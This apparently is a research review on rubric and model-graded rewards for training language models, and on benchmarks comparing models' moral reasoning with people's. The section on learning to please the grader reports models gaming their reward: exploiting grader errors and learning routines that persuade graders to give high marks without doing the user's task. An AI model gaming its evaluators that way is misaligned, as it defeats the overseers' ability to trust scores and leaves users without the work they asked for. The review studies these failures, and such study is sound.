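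Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from a looser method, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and then gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with these ratings and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. Qwen scored 23.9% when the grader rated answers without a rubric during training, and 35.9% when the grader had a rubric for each question. About two thirds of that improvement may come from having a good answer to compare with, since a grader with a reference answer but no rubric produced a score of 31.7%. The language model that wrote the rubrics had also seen reference answers. Qwen scored 34.8% when the rubrics were written by people, so the model-written rubrics were about as useful.

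A cheap grader can be good enough for training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of graders, then had three leading models mark the results. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model chosen with hindsight, came within about one point of the best grader on average and cost around 1% as much to run as the leading models. But some graders made the models worse. One left a 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting score, and an 8-billion-parameter model got worse when it graded its own answers. Since language models also gave the final marks, the study mainly shows that cheap graders can replace expensive ones. It provides little evidence on whether either would agree with a doctor or a lawyer.

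Developers can combine rubrics with a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work on mathematics that uses a rubric to penalize unsound steps that a check of the final answer would miss. It also cites a study in which combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no grader. It rewards a chain of thought for making an example answer, such as a written proof, more probable. Suppose one chain gives the example a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The method tries to raise the average of the two probabilities' logarithms, which is −1.20. This average cannot exceed the logarithm of the average probability, here −0.69, so raising it also raises a lower limit on the model's overall chance of producing the example.

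The method did as well as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers and better on data that included full proofs, where RLVR could use only some of the examples. But it still needs somebody to write a good answer first, so on a moral dilemma the model would learn to favour the view of whoever wrote the answer.

### Learning to please the grader

A model in training becomes more likely to write whatever earns a high reward, even if the grader gave that reward by mistake. Liu and colleagues studied this using one grader to give rewards during training and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, to score the results. When the training grader scored without reasoning first, the model learned to exploit that grader's errors, so its scores from that grader kept rising while its scores from the stronger grader began to fall.

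When graders reasoned before marking, the model learned a routine for persuading graders to give high marks instead of doing what the user had asked. The stronger grader's marks also rose, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. With such a routine, the small model Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. A second opinion from another language model is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

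The chat results need the same caution, because language models judged them too. Bhaskar and colleagues' best model, with eight billion parameters, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on average across chat and writing tests, which may partly reflect the graders' preferences. Yin and colleagues checked their results with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the mathematics-trained model's fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

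A grader can also reward the wrong thing when no one is trying to fool it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that ready-made language-model judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model text, even when they used automatically generated rubrics. Training a model on such a judge's scores would make its writing worse while its scores improved.

Automatic checkers also have loopholes. For example, a faulty program can pass its software tests. Developers can usually fix this by adding another test, because they agree on what the program should do. With a value-laden question, they may disagree about whether there is a loophole. If a grader prefers answers that carefully present both sides, the model will learn to write them even when one side is plainly wrong. Developers would disagree about whether that is a grading error or fairness.

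### Learning by choosing

A rival explanation is that progress depends mainly on agency, meaning how much of the process the learner controls before feedback arrives, rather than on the availability of checkers. People learn to write, judge character and choose research projects from feedback that is late, noisy and incomplete. They gradually develop their own sense of whether their work is going well, and outside feedback only has to keep that sense roughly accurate.

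An experiment by Held and Hein illustrates the idea. They raised kittens in pairs, so that one walked around a chamber while the other rode in a small gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to coordinate its movements normally with what it saw. The other didn't put out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface, and it didn't avoid visible drops.

During pretraining, a model predicts text that other people wrote, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. In reinforcement learning, it gets plenty of practice making its own attempts at problems, but the developer still chooses them, so the model gets almost no practice deciding which problems are worth solving. This limits mathematical reasoning less because a model can test its own ideas as it works, for instance by trying a conjecture on a simple case. It can't easily test a plan for a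 novel or a career that way.

Huan and colleagues' experiment gives this explanation some support. They trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems. The copy trained by reinforcement learning, which made its own attempts, kept its other abilities, while the copy that imitated a larger model lost many of them. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning may have disturbed less of what the model already knew. Huan and colleagues found that it changed the network's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did.

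In Yin and colleagues' runs, the model's chat scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. For these single replies, the differences came from the prompts and the reward. Agency doesn't explain them, because the model had the same amount of control in every run, writing its own attempts at problems the researchers had chosen.

The agency explanation is more plausible for work that takes months, like choosing a line of research. Such work is also very hard to check, so both explanations predict slow progress. To tell them apart, researchers could let one model choose its own projects and give another model the same projects and feedback. If the first model developed better judgement and the second didn't, better graders alone wouldn't be enough to teach that judgement.

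## How does models' moral reasoning compare with people's?

To find out whether models' moral reasoning lags behind their mathematics, researchers must score it without an answer key. They compare answers with majority opinion, ask people to rate them, or use a rubric, and "human level" means something different under each method.

If the standard is majority opinion, a model reaches human level when it sides with most people as often as a typical person does. If 80% of people agree about each of 100 cases, and different people dissent each time, the average person will side with the majority in 80 cases, while a model that always predicts the majority will score 100. The model would look superhuman, but its score would only show that it can predict majority opinion. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make the same point about arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly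 predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger.

When a program relies on a moral expert, its answers depend on which expert is chosen. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a professional medical ethicist. For each scenario, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, applied to each possible response, and then chose the right response. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories, so MedEthEx could at best approximate the views of the ethicist who trained it.

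Researchers can also ask people to rate advice from models and humans. By this measure, a model is at human level if readers rate its advice as highly as a person's. Graders using a rubric give credit for the considerations an answer raises and how it handles them, so two answers with opposite conclusions can both do well. But a rubric score of 70% is hard to compare with human level until people have done the same task under the same conditions.

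### A thousand dilemmas

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) uses rubrics to grade models' responses to 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about three fifths of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to make the decision itself. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back because Alex, the strongest climber, shows mild signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would lose medical data that the team can't collect again this season, but going on could put Alex's life at risk.

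Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote the rubrics. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. The writers gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the expedition, weighing the research against a colleague's well-being and reaching a clear conclusion each have a weight of +3. Noting the threat to grant funding has a weight of +2, and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with the physiologist has a weight of −3.

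An answer's score is the share of the total weight it earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Its decisions agreed with an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on half of the dilemmas. They graded each model's chain of thought separately from its final answer.

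| What the criteria cover | Chain of thought | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Weighing considerations and justifying the result | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helping the person to decide | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Models did best at avoiding harm, which developers train them to do, and worst at weighing considerations against each other. The paper's pessimistic conclusions rest mostly on the chain-of-thought scores in the first column. These are less reliable than the final-answer scores because companies such as OpenAI and Google usually show only a summary of the chain of thought, which can omit a consideration that the model used. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1% on its summaries and 74.3% on its final answers, which are what people read when they ask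 for advice.

An answer can also score low for weighing considerations even if its logic is sound. In one dilemma, an AI tutor at a chess academy must decide whether to help its pupils less. Chiu and colleagues criticise Gemini 2.5 Pro for not saying that pupils who stop thinking for themselves will do worse in tournaments. The point is sensible, but an answer could leave it out and still be well reasoned.

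Each model also had to reason within a named moral theory on another 150 cases. Final answers scored highest, at 77.4%, on Kant's theory, which forbids acting on a principle that you couldn't consistently want everyone to follow. They scored lowest, at 68.8%, on David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a fair bargain. As a possible explanation, Chiu and colleagues suggest that Kantian and utilitarian ideas may appear more often in the academic literature.

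### Does skill at mathematics predict moral reasoning?

Models that do well on other benchmarks do not reliably do well on MoReBench, which suggests that moral reasoning does not depend mostly on general reasoning ability. Chiu and colleagues compared models' MoReBench scores with their results on AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam and Chatbot Arena, which records which replies users prefer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for chains of thought and from −0.12 to 0.43 for final answers.

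These results are weak evidence that moral reasoning improves separately from mathematics. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the data are compatible with a true correlation well above the highest one observed. The final-answer scores also range only from 63.4% to 77.6%, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Length affects the ranking too, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the shortest final answers, averaging about 2,000 characters, and got the lowest score. Chiu and colleagues also report a score divided by length, on which Claude Sonnet 4 came first. This correction is harsh, since an answer twice as long needs twice the score to rank equally. Because the same model can come first or last depending on how much brevity counts, the test is weak evidence of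 which models reason best.

The test also lacks a clear human score, so the published figures don't show whether the models did better or worse than experts. In a check on 30 dilemmas, expert philosophers wrote arguments of about 500 words. The best ones averaged 0.53 for one choice and 0.55 for the opposite choice, so the rubrics don't seem to favour either conclusion. If 0.53 means 53%, the models' final answers scored well above the philosophers' arguments, though the models' answers were also longer. But the formula printed in the paper counts each criterion as +1 or −1, so its scores could run from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.53 corresponds to about 77%, slightly above the models' average of 72%.

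### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench underestimates models because it gave models and expert philosophers different tasks. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might cover, while the models only had to give their reasoning and a decision. A good answer to a dilemma rarely mentions every possible consideration.

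A study reported in June 2026 had models write rubrics from the same instructions that philosophers had followed. For 100 dilemmas, MoReBench's automated judge checked how many of the points in the human rubric also appeared in the model's, taking each point's weight into account.

| Model | Human points captured by its rubric | Score of its ordinary answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
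| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three rows support their argument. These models can list most of what a philosopher would raise, so leaving a point out of an ordinary answer doesn't necessarily mean they can't produce it. Length may have helped GPT-5.4, whose rubrics were much longer than the human ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's were about as long as the philosophers' and still captured 83.6%.

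The other four rows show the limits of the measure. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured more of the human points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Rubric-writing probably measures knowledge of which considerations usually matter, which even small models pick up from their training text, rather than moral reasoning as a whole. A student can know that a doctor should respect a patient's wishes and also prevent harm, and still not know what to do when the patient refuses treatment.

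Zhu and Lazar concede part of this. They say that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, while an open answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a sound argument. They also accept that a rubric can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the preceding argument. Testing that would require checking for logical errors, which the method doesn't do.

How much the rubrics overlap also depends on how strictly we match them. Zhu and Lazar also converted each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. By this method, 46.5% of the human considerations had no close match among the models'. They warn that the method can miss a match when two criteria express the same concern in different words. The judge, by contrast, may wrongly accept a vague criterion as a match for a precise one.

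### What each side leaves out

Zhu and Lazar also counted considerations that appeared in only the model's rubric or only the human's, using 100 dilemmas with many points that only humans seemed to have raised. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 instances only in the model's rubric and 2,542 only in the human's, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1.

In one of their examples, a music journalist, Alex, has to decide whether to write an article celebrating a band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the human rubric mentioned that the other band members may be blameless, and that another journalist may write the article if Alex refuses. Only GPT-5.4's rubric mentioned that the investigation is ongoing, that Alex is a lifelong fan and might be biased, and that Alex could consult an editor.

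All of these points are good, but the human ones are more specific to the case. The overall counts show a similar pattern. Humans and models had almost the same number of one-sided points about consequences, 917 and 878. The models' largest advantage, 2,559 to 542, was in a category that covers framing the dilemma fairly, connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as moral content. Without that category, the models' overall lead falls to about 1.6 to 1.

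### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

The reanalysis also found that many criteria in the human rubrics don't follow MoReBench's instructions, which say that a criterion should describe something most good answers would include. For example, in a dilemma about refusing medication, one criterion requires the answer to explain that refusal "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which a good answer could easily omit.

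GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public set and proposed a more general version whenever one seemed too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. The criterion about the therapist now requires the answer to cover the practical implications of declining medication, including for future treatment. With the new rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

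Some of this increase is a fair correction, because the original criteria broke the test's own rules. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the models reasoned badly. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the new rubrics, less than a point below GPT-5.4. A test that barely separates these two models is close to saturation, and it may be worse than before at distinguishing good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Rescoring the deliberately weak answers that experts wrote for the original study would help show how much worse.

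The standard for "too specific" is also uncertain. When three language models separately judged a sample of human criteria, all three rejected only 23.8% of them. Rewriting only those would have changed about half as many criteria. All the judges were language models, which may prefer how models write.

The reanalysis gives good reason not to infer poor moral reasoning from a score of 70%, but it doesn't show that models weigh considerations as well as people do. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that without human answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is below, at or above human level.

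### Finding what matters in a story

Kilov, Lazar and colleagues had compared models with people more directly a year earlier. They gave six models and a group of ordinary people the same short stories and asked them to list the morally relevant features, say how important each one was, explain why it mattered, decide what to do, and name any further information that would help. Other people then read two sets of answers to the same story and chose the better answer for each of the five tasks.

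The team analysed these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant in a contest a strength β. The chance that a reader prefers *i* to *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

On a scale that sets the human answers at 0, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for finding relevant features in the first experiment, so readers would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

That experiment used 12 stories from published research. In one, a man named Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details mixed in. In one, Julian has just read a book about how intelligent octopuses are. His grandmother then serves him grilled octopus at her birthday dinner, among candles, fine china and cocktail glasses. Readers aren't told that eating the octopus raises a moral question.

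| Task | Published stories | New stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding relevant features | 4 of 6 models better than people | 3 of 6 worse |
| Judging their importance | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No significant difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No significant difference |
| Spotting missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed most on the first task, where its estimated chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53% with the published stories to 41% with the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overstate models' moral reasoning ability, because the author of a standard story has already removed irrelevant details and chosen words like "steal" or "lie" that signal what is at stake. In a real dilemma, people have to notice the moral question themselves.

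This explanation is plausible, and it concerns a skill that MoReBench hardly tests, since its dilemmas end with a question about which of two options to take. But the second experiment changed several things at once, any of which could have contributed to the reversal. The new stories contained irrelevant details and couldn't have been in the models' training data. Different people wrote the human answers, and different readers judged them. Three of the six models, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, also did no worse than people at finding relevant features in the new stories.

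The human answers weren't typical either, because the researchers collected several for each story and picked the best, but used each model's first answer. A model that matched the human answers therefore probably did better than the average participant, and one that fell short may still have been average or better. All six models are now old, so the study is now useful mainly for its method. A test with messier stories would show whether the models of late 2026 still miss things that people notice.

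### Advice that readers prefer

In the studies that favour models most, ordinary readers rate moral advice. In an early one, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by university students, without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's more highly.

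In the second study of *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times' advice column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first study, raters also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though by small margins.

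Scientific American reports that an early version of the paper claimed language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The title of the published version claims only *perceived* expertise, which is what the ratings measured.

Perceived expertise still matters because if readers trust a model's advice as much as a respected columnist's, many of them will probably follow it. The ratings also show that models can produce moral advice that is neither clumsy nor obviously shallow. The considered agreement of many lay readers is some evidence of quality too, since moral advice is so hard to check in any other way.

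*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, objects that readers may be responding more to the writing than to the reasoning. Models write fluent, orderly and considerate prose, which readers can easily mistake for good judgement. Raters also don't have to live with the results of the advice, and they may prefer advice that agrees with what they already think, even though good advice is sometimes unwelcome.

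Better study designs can address some of these problems. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that its replies would resemble his. They also recruited judges with knowledge and experience of ethical decision-making. But the judges compared how useful the advice was, which doesn't show whether it was right.

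A result from Kilov and colleagues makes it harder to treat GPT-4o's win over Appiah as a win over an expert. In their second experiment, lay readers didn't rate professional moral philosophers' answers above ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. Training in philosophy may not improve how people handle everyday dilemmas, in which case beating a philosopher is no harder than beating a thoughtful member of the public. Or perhaps it does, but untrained readers can't see the improvement, in which case their preference for GPT-4o can't establish that it reasoned better than Appiah.

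## Are models' moral judgements stable and made for the right reasons?

The readers who preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's saw only the finished advice, not what had led to it. In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in Nature that a model's reasons matter too. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which depends on why the model gives them. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, one of the group, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

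The reasons behind a model's judgements matter when circumstances change. Suppose two programs recommend the same patients for organ transplants in 100 past cases. One weighs urgency against the chance of success, while the other favours patients with longer files, because sicker patients tend to have them. If the hospital shortens its forms, file length may no longer reflect how sick a patient is, and the programs could start to disagree. Haas and colleagues therefore think that competence, meaning good judgement for the right reasons, would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when large numbers of people rely on it.

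Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing models for moral competence. One is that a model can imitate moral reasoning, because its training text includes the standard dilemmas and what philosophers have said about them. They therefore want tests to use new questions that a model can't have seen, and their paper includes one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

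Moral questions also involve many considerations, and which ones matter depends on the case. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party. A competent model should take the party into account when judging the lie, but not the day of the week, which is morally irrelevant here.

The third difficulty is that morality varies between cultures and professions, and the same model can give answers based on incompatible moral views. In MoReBench, for example, models produced arguments from Kant's theory and from Gauthier's on request. A model that gives two users opposite advice may be adapting to their different values, or it may lack a consistent way of weighing the considerations.

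Researchers can't directly observe which considerations led to a model's answer, so they mostly change the question and see whether the answer changes. This can show that a model lacks moral competence but can't prove that it is competent, because a program that answered "wrong" to every question would also be perfectly stable.

### Labels, smells and feelings

Very small changes to a question can affect a model's moral verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral preferences, which came from tests of this kind, don't hold up.

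Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas and found that some biases were stronger in the models. The models favoured doing nothing more than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

Irrelevant emotional context can also affect models' moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The texts described a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, for example. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might actually excuse someone from a duty. They put each text before a moral question, joined by the word "Later", and measured how likely the model was to choose the action that followed a common moral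 rule.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered its probability of choosing the right action by more than 30% on average, compared with no text. Compared with a neutral text, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10%, so most of Llama's drop came from having any story before the question. The images had effects of less than 2%.

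GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study. Unpleasant texts made it somewhat less likely to follow moral rules in its own choices, but had no significant effect on its judgements of other people. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect in easy cases, whereas telling it to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

Qwen3-4B's reasoning suggests an explanation. The model wrote that the user might be in a bad mood after the earlier experience, and considered this when deciding what the user would do. It seems to have treated the question partly as a request to predict behaviour. That would be more a misunderstanding of the task than a moral bias, but the answer would be no more useful to someone who wanted advice.

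In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) attributed an emotion to the person acting. They took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum and rewrote each one twice, once with a positive feeling and once with a negative one, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each action was on a scale from 1 to 7.

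| Average change in rating | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 |

On a second set of questions, adding an emotion sometimes led models to get a clear moral distinction backwards. For example, it's reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. With a negative emotion added, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

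Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts. This conclusion is weak because it rests on only four people, and three of them changed their ratings more in response to negative emotions than GPT-5.1 did, though not all in the same direction. The emotions are also sometimes relevant. Remorse made models more lenient, as it does many people, because someone who feels remorse at least recognises that there may be something to regret.

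*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that extra context made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. The effect was largest when the context concerned the consequences of the action. A competent judge should often respond to consequences, so some of this shift may reflect good judgement.

### Can a model rank its values?

Other researchers have tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Suppose a military AI system has to choose among three equally useful targets. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, the second would destroy an ally's tank, and the third would destroy a religious site. The system judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first.

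Suppose a model judges one act worse than a second, the second worse than a third, and the third worse than the first. Each judgement may sound sensible, but together they form a circle. If the first act has a wrongness score of 3 and the second a score of 2, the third must score below 2 and also above 3. Judgements that avoid such circles are called transitive. A model whose judgements aren't transitive can't be choosing by ranking the values at stake.

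This example comes from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models in this way. The seven values tested, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model read one-sentence descriptions of two violations and chose the worse one. The six sets of descriptions ranged from most to least severe, and each set appeared in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

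The models had to answer with a single number, and the researchers read the probability of each number directly. They then applied three tests:

- **Weak:** one ranking of the seven values must fit all 21 pairs, with the model favouring the higher-ranked violation at least half the time.
- **Strict:** the same, but at least 90% of the time.
- **Mixed:** the model may switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive.

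The mixed test matters because Haas and colleagues think that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. It still limits what the model can do. If *P*(*xy*) is the probability of judging *x* worse than *y*, then

*P*(*xy*) + *P*(*yz*) − *P*(*xz*) ≤ 1

If 80% of a model's rankings put *x* above *y* and 80% put *y* above *z*, at least 60% must do both and therefore put *x* above *z*.

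The models passed the weak test in 36 of the 60 sets, the mixed test in 13 and the strict test in 8. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict test in 6.

Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures, but even a 60% pass rate means that the choices have a lot of structure. A model choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking from its 21 choices only about once in 400 attempts (7!/2²¹).

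Presentation order had a more worrying effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of failures. Some of these changes may have been small, since moving a single value counts as a change. But in one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst before the swap and second from last after it, and most of the other values reversed too. A strong bias towards whichever description comes first, or second, would produce this kind of reversal.

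When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, the instability seemed to disappear. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, as most people ranked them in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers call the average ranking an artefact. It could also be a fair estimate of an underlying tendency, because averaging over both orders removes a preference for one position. However, a user who asks once gets a single, unstable answer rather than the average. The shared ranking may also reflect the severity of the examples, because human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty ones in every set.

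None of the models could reason before answering. We don't know whether reasoning would make their choices more consistent, so the results may not apply to the reasoning models people now use.

### High-minded reasons for ordinary choices

A model can also give reasons that don't match its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected over 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The dilemmas included Heinz and the drug he can't afford, the runaway trolley and a broken promise. Language models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

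| Stage | Typical reason | Models' answers | People (approximate norms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | What others expect | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Following rules | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethics | 31% | 5% |

Most models' reasons broadly matched their choices. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, repeatedly combined Stage 5 or 6 reasons with choices that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. For example, an answer might be based on the universal value of human life but conclude that Heinz should obey the law. The gap between reasons and choices was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both trained for reasoning.

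Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning during training that rewards answers people find ethical, and that this language has little to do with how the models choose.

The models also reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. Of the six, the trolley dilemma had the highest average stage (5.61) and the stolen food dilemma the lowest (5.28). People tend to move between stages depending on the situation, so Kasat and colleagues take the models' uniformity as a sign that they aren't responding to the particular problem.

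Kohlberg's scale is a poor basis for some of these conclusions. It classifies reasons, and people can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma with reasons from any stage. Someone at Stage 6 might refuse to steal because he thinks everyone's property deserves equal respect. Calling a choice "low-stage" therefore requires an extra assumption, and without it some of the mismatches may disappear.

The uniformity is also less striking because 86% of answers fall in the top two stages, which leaves little room for variation. Two Stage 5 answers can raise quite different considerations, so equal scores don't show that a model ignored the details.

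It is also unclear why a model should resemble the average person on Kohlberg's scale. Models learn from text that includes a lot of moral philosophy, and a philosophy lecturer would probably also score above Stage 4. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that the scale undervalues reasons based on care and relationships. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute the scale and that its top stages resemble what developers train models to say. The mismatch between reasons and choices is still their most useful finding, but human judges need to check it by reading each answer and deciding whether the recommendation follows from the argument.

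### Four conditions for coherent values

In September 2026, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argued that today's models lack something more basic than good values. Whatever values a developer wants a model to follow, the model needs a coherent way of getting from situations to decisions. They set four conditions:

1. Rewording a situation shouldn't change the decision.
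2. As one morally relevant quantity rises, such as the harm at stake, the decision may change once but shouldn't go back and forth.
3. The model shouldn't act as if it were tossing a coin.
4. It shouldn't choose an option when everyone affected prefers another one that the rules allow.

They tested nine leading models in three invented jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The team wrote five versions of the story at each of five levels of harm, and ran each of the 25 stories 100 times. They didn't say which choice was right. In further runs they added facts that settled the matter, such as the manager giving permission.

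No model behaved coherently in all three jobs, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by as much as 99 percentage points. Chance can't explain a change that large, since a rate based on 100 runs has a standard error of at most five points. But that is the largest change among 135 combinations of model, job and level of harm, so we can infer little from it about the typical case.

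Libert and colleagues combine the four scores using a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. A model with 0.9 on three conditions and 0.1 on the fourth gets 0.52, although its ordinary average is 0.7. Using a geometric mean makes sense if all four conditions are necessary.

The third condition is the most debatable. Choosing at random between two equally good options isn't irrational, though a company may reasonably object if its software treats identical customers differently. The conclusion that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to these models is also too strong. Coherence comes in degrees, and a model that is coherent in one job can follow a developer's values there. The result is a good reason to test a model separately for each use.

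### People are inconsistent too

One could reply that people would fail many of these tests too. The order and wording of questions affect human moral judgements. *A moral Turing test* describes how people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others if they have to push him themselves. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question whether such experiments are valid.

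People also justify their moral judgements after the fact. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that these judgements come mostly from quick, emotional intuitions, and that people use reasoning mainly to defend them afterwards.

This reply successfully answers the argument that inconsistency alone proves models are below human level. Most of the studies also didn't test people, so they can't support that conclusion.

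| Study | Human comparison |
| --- | --- |
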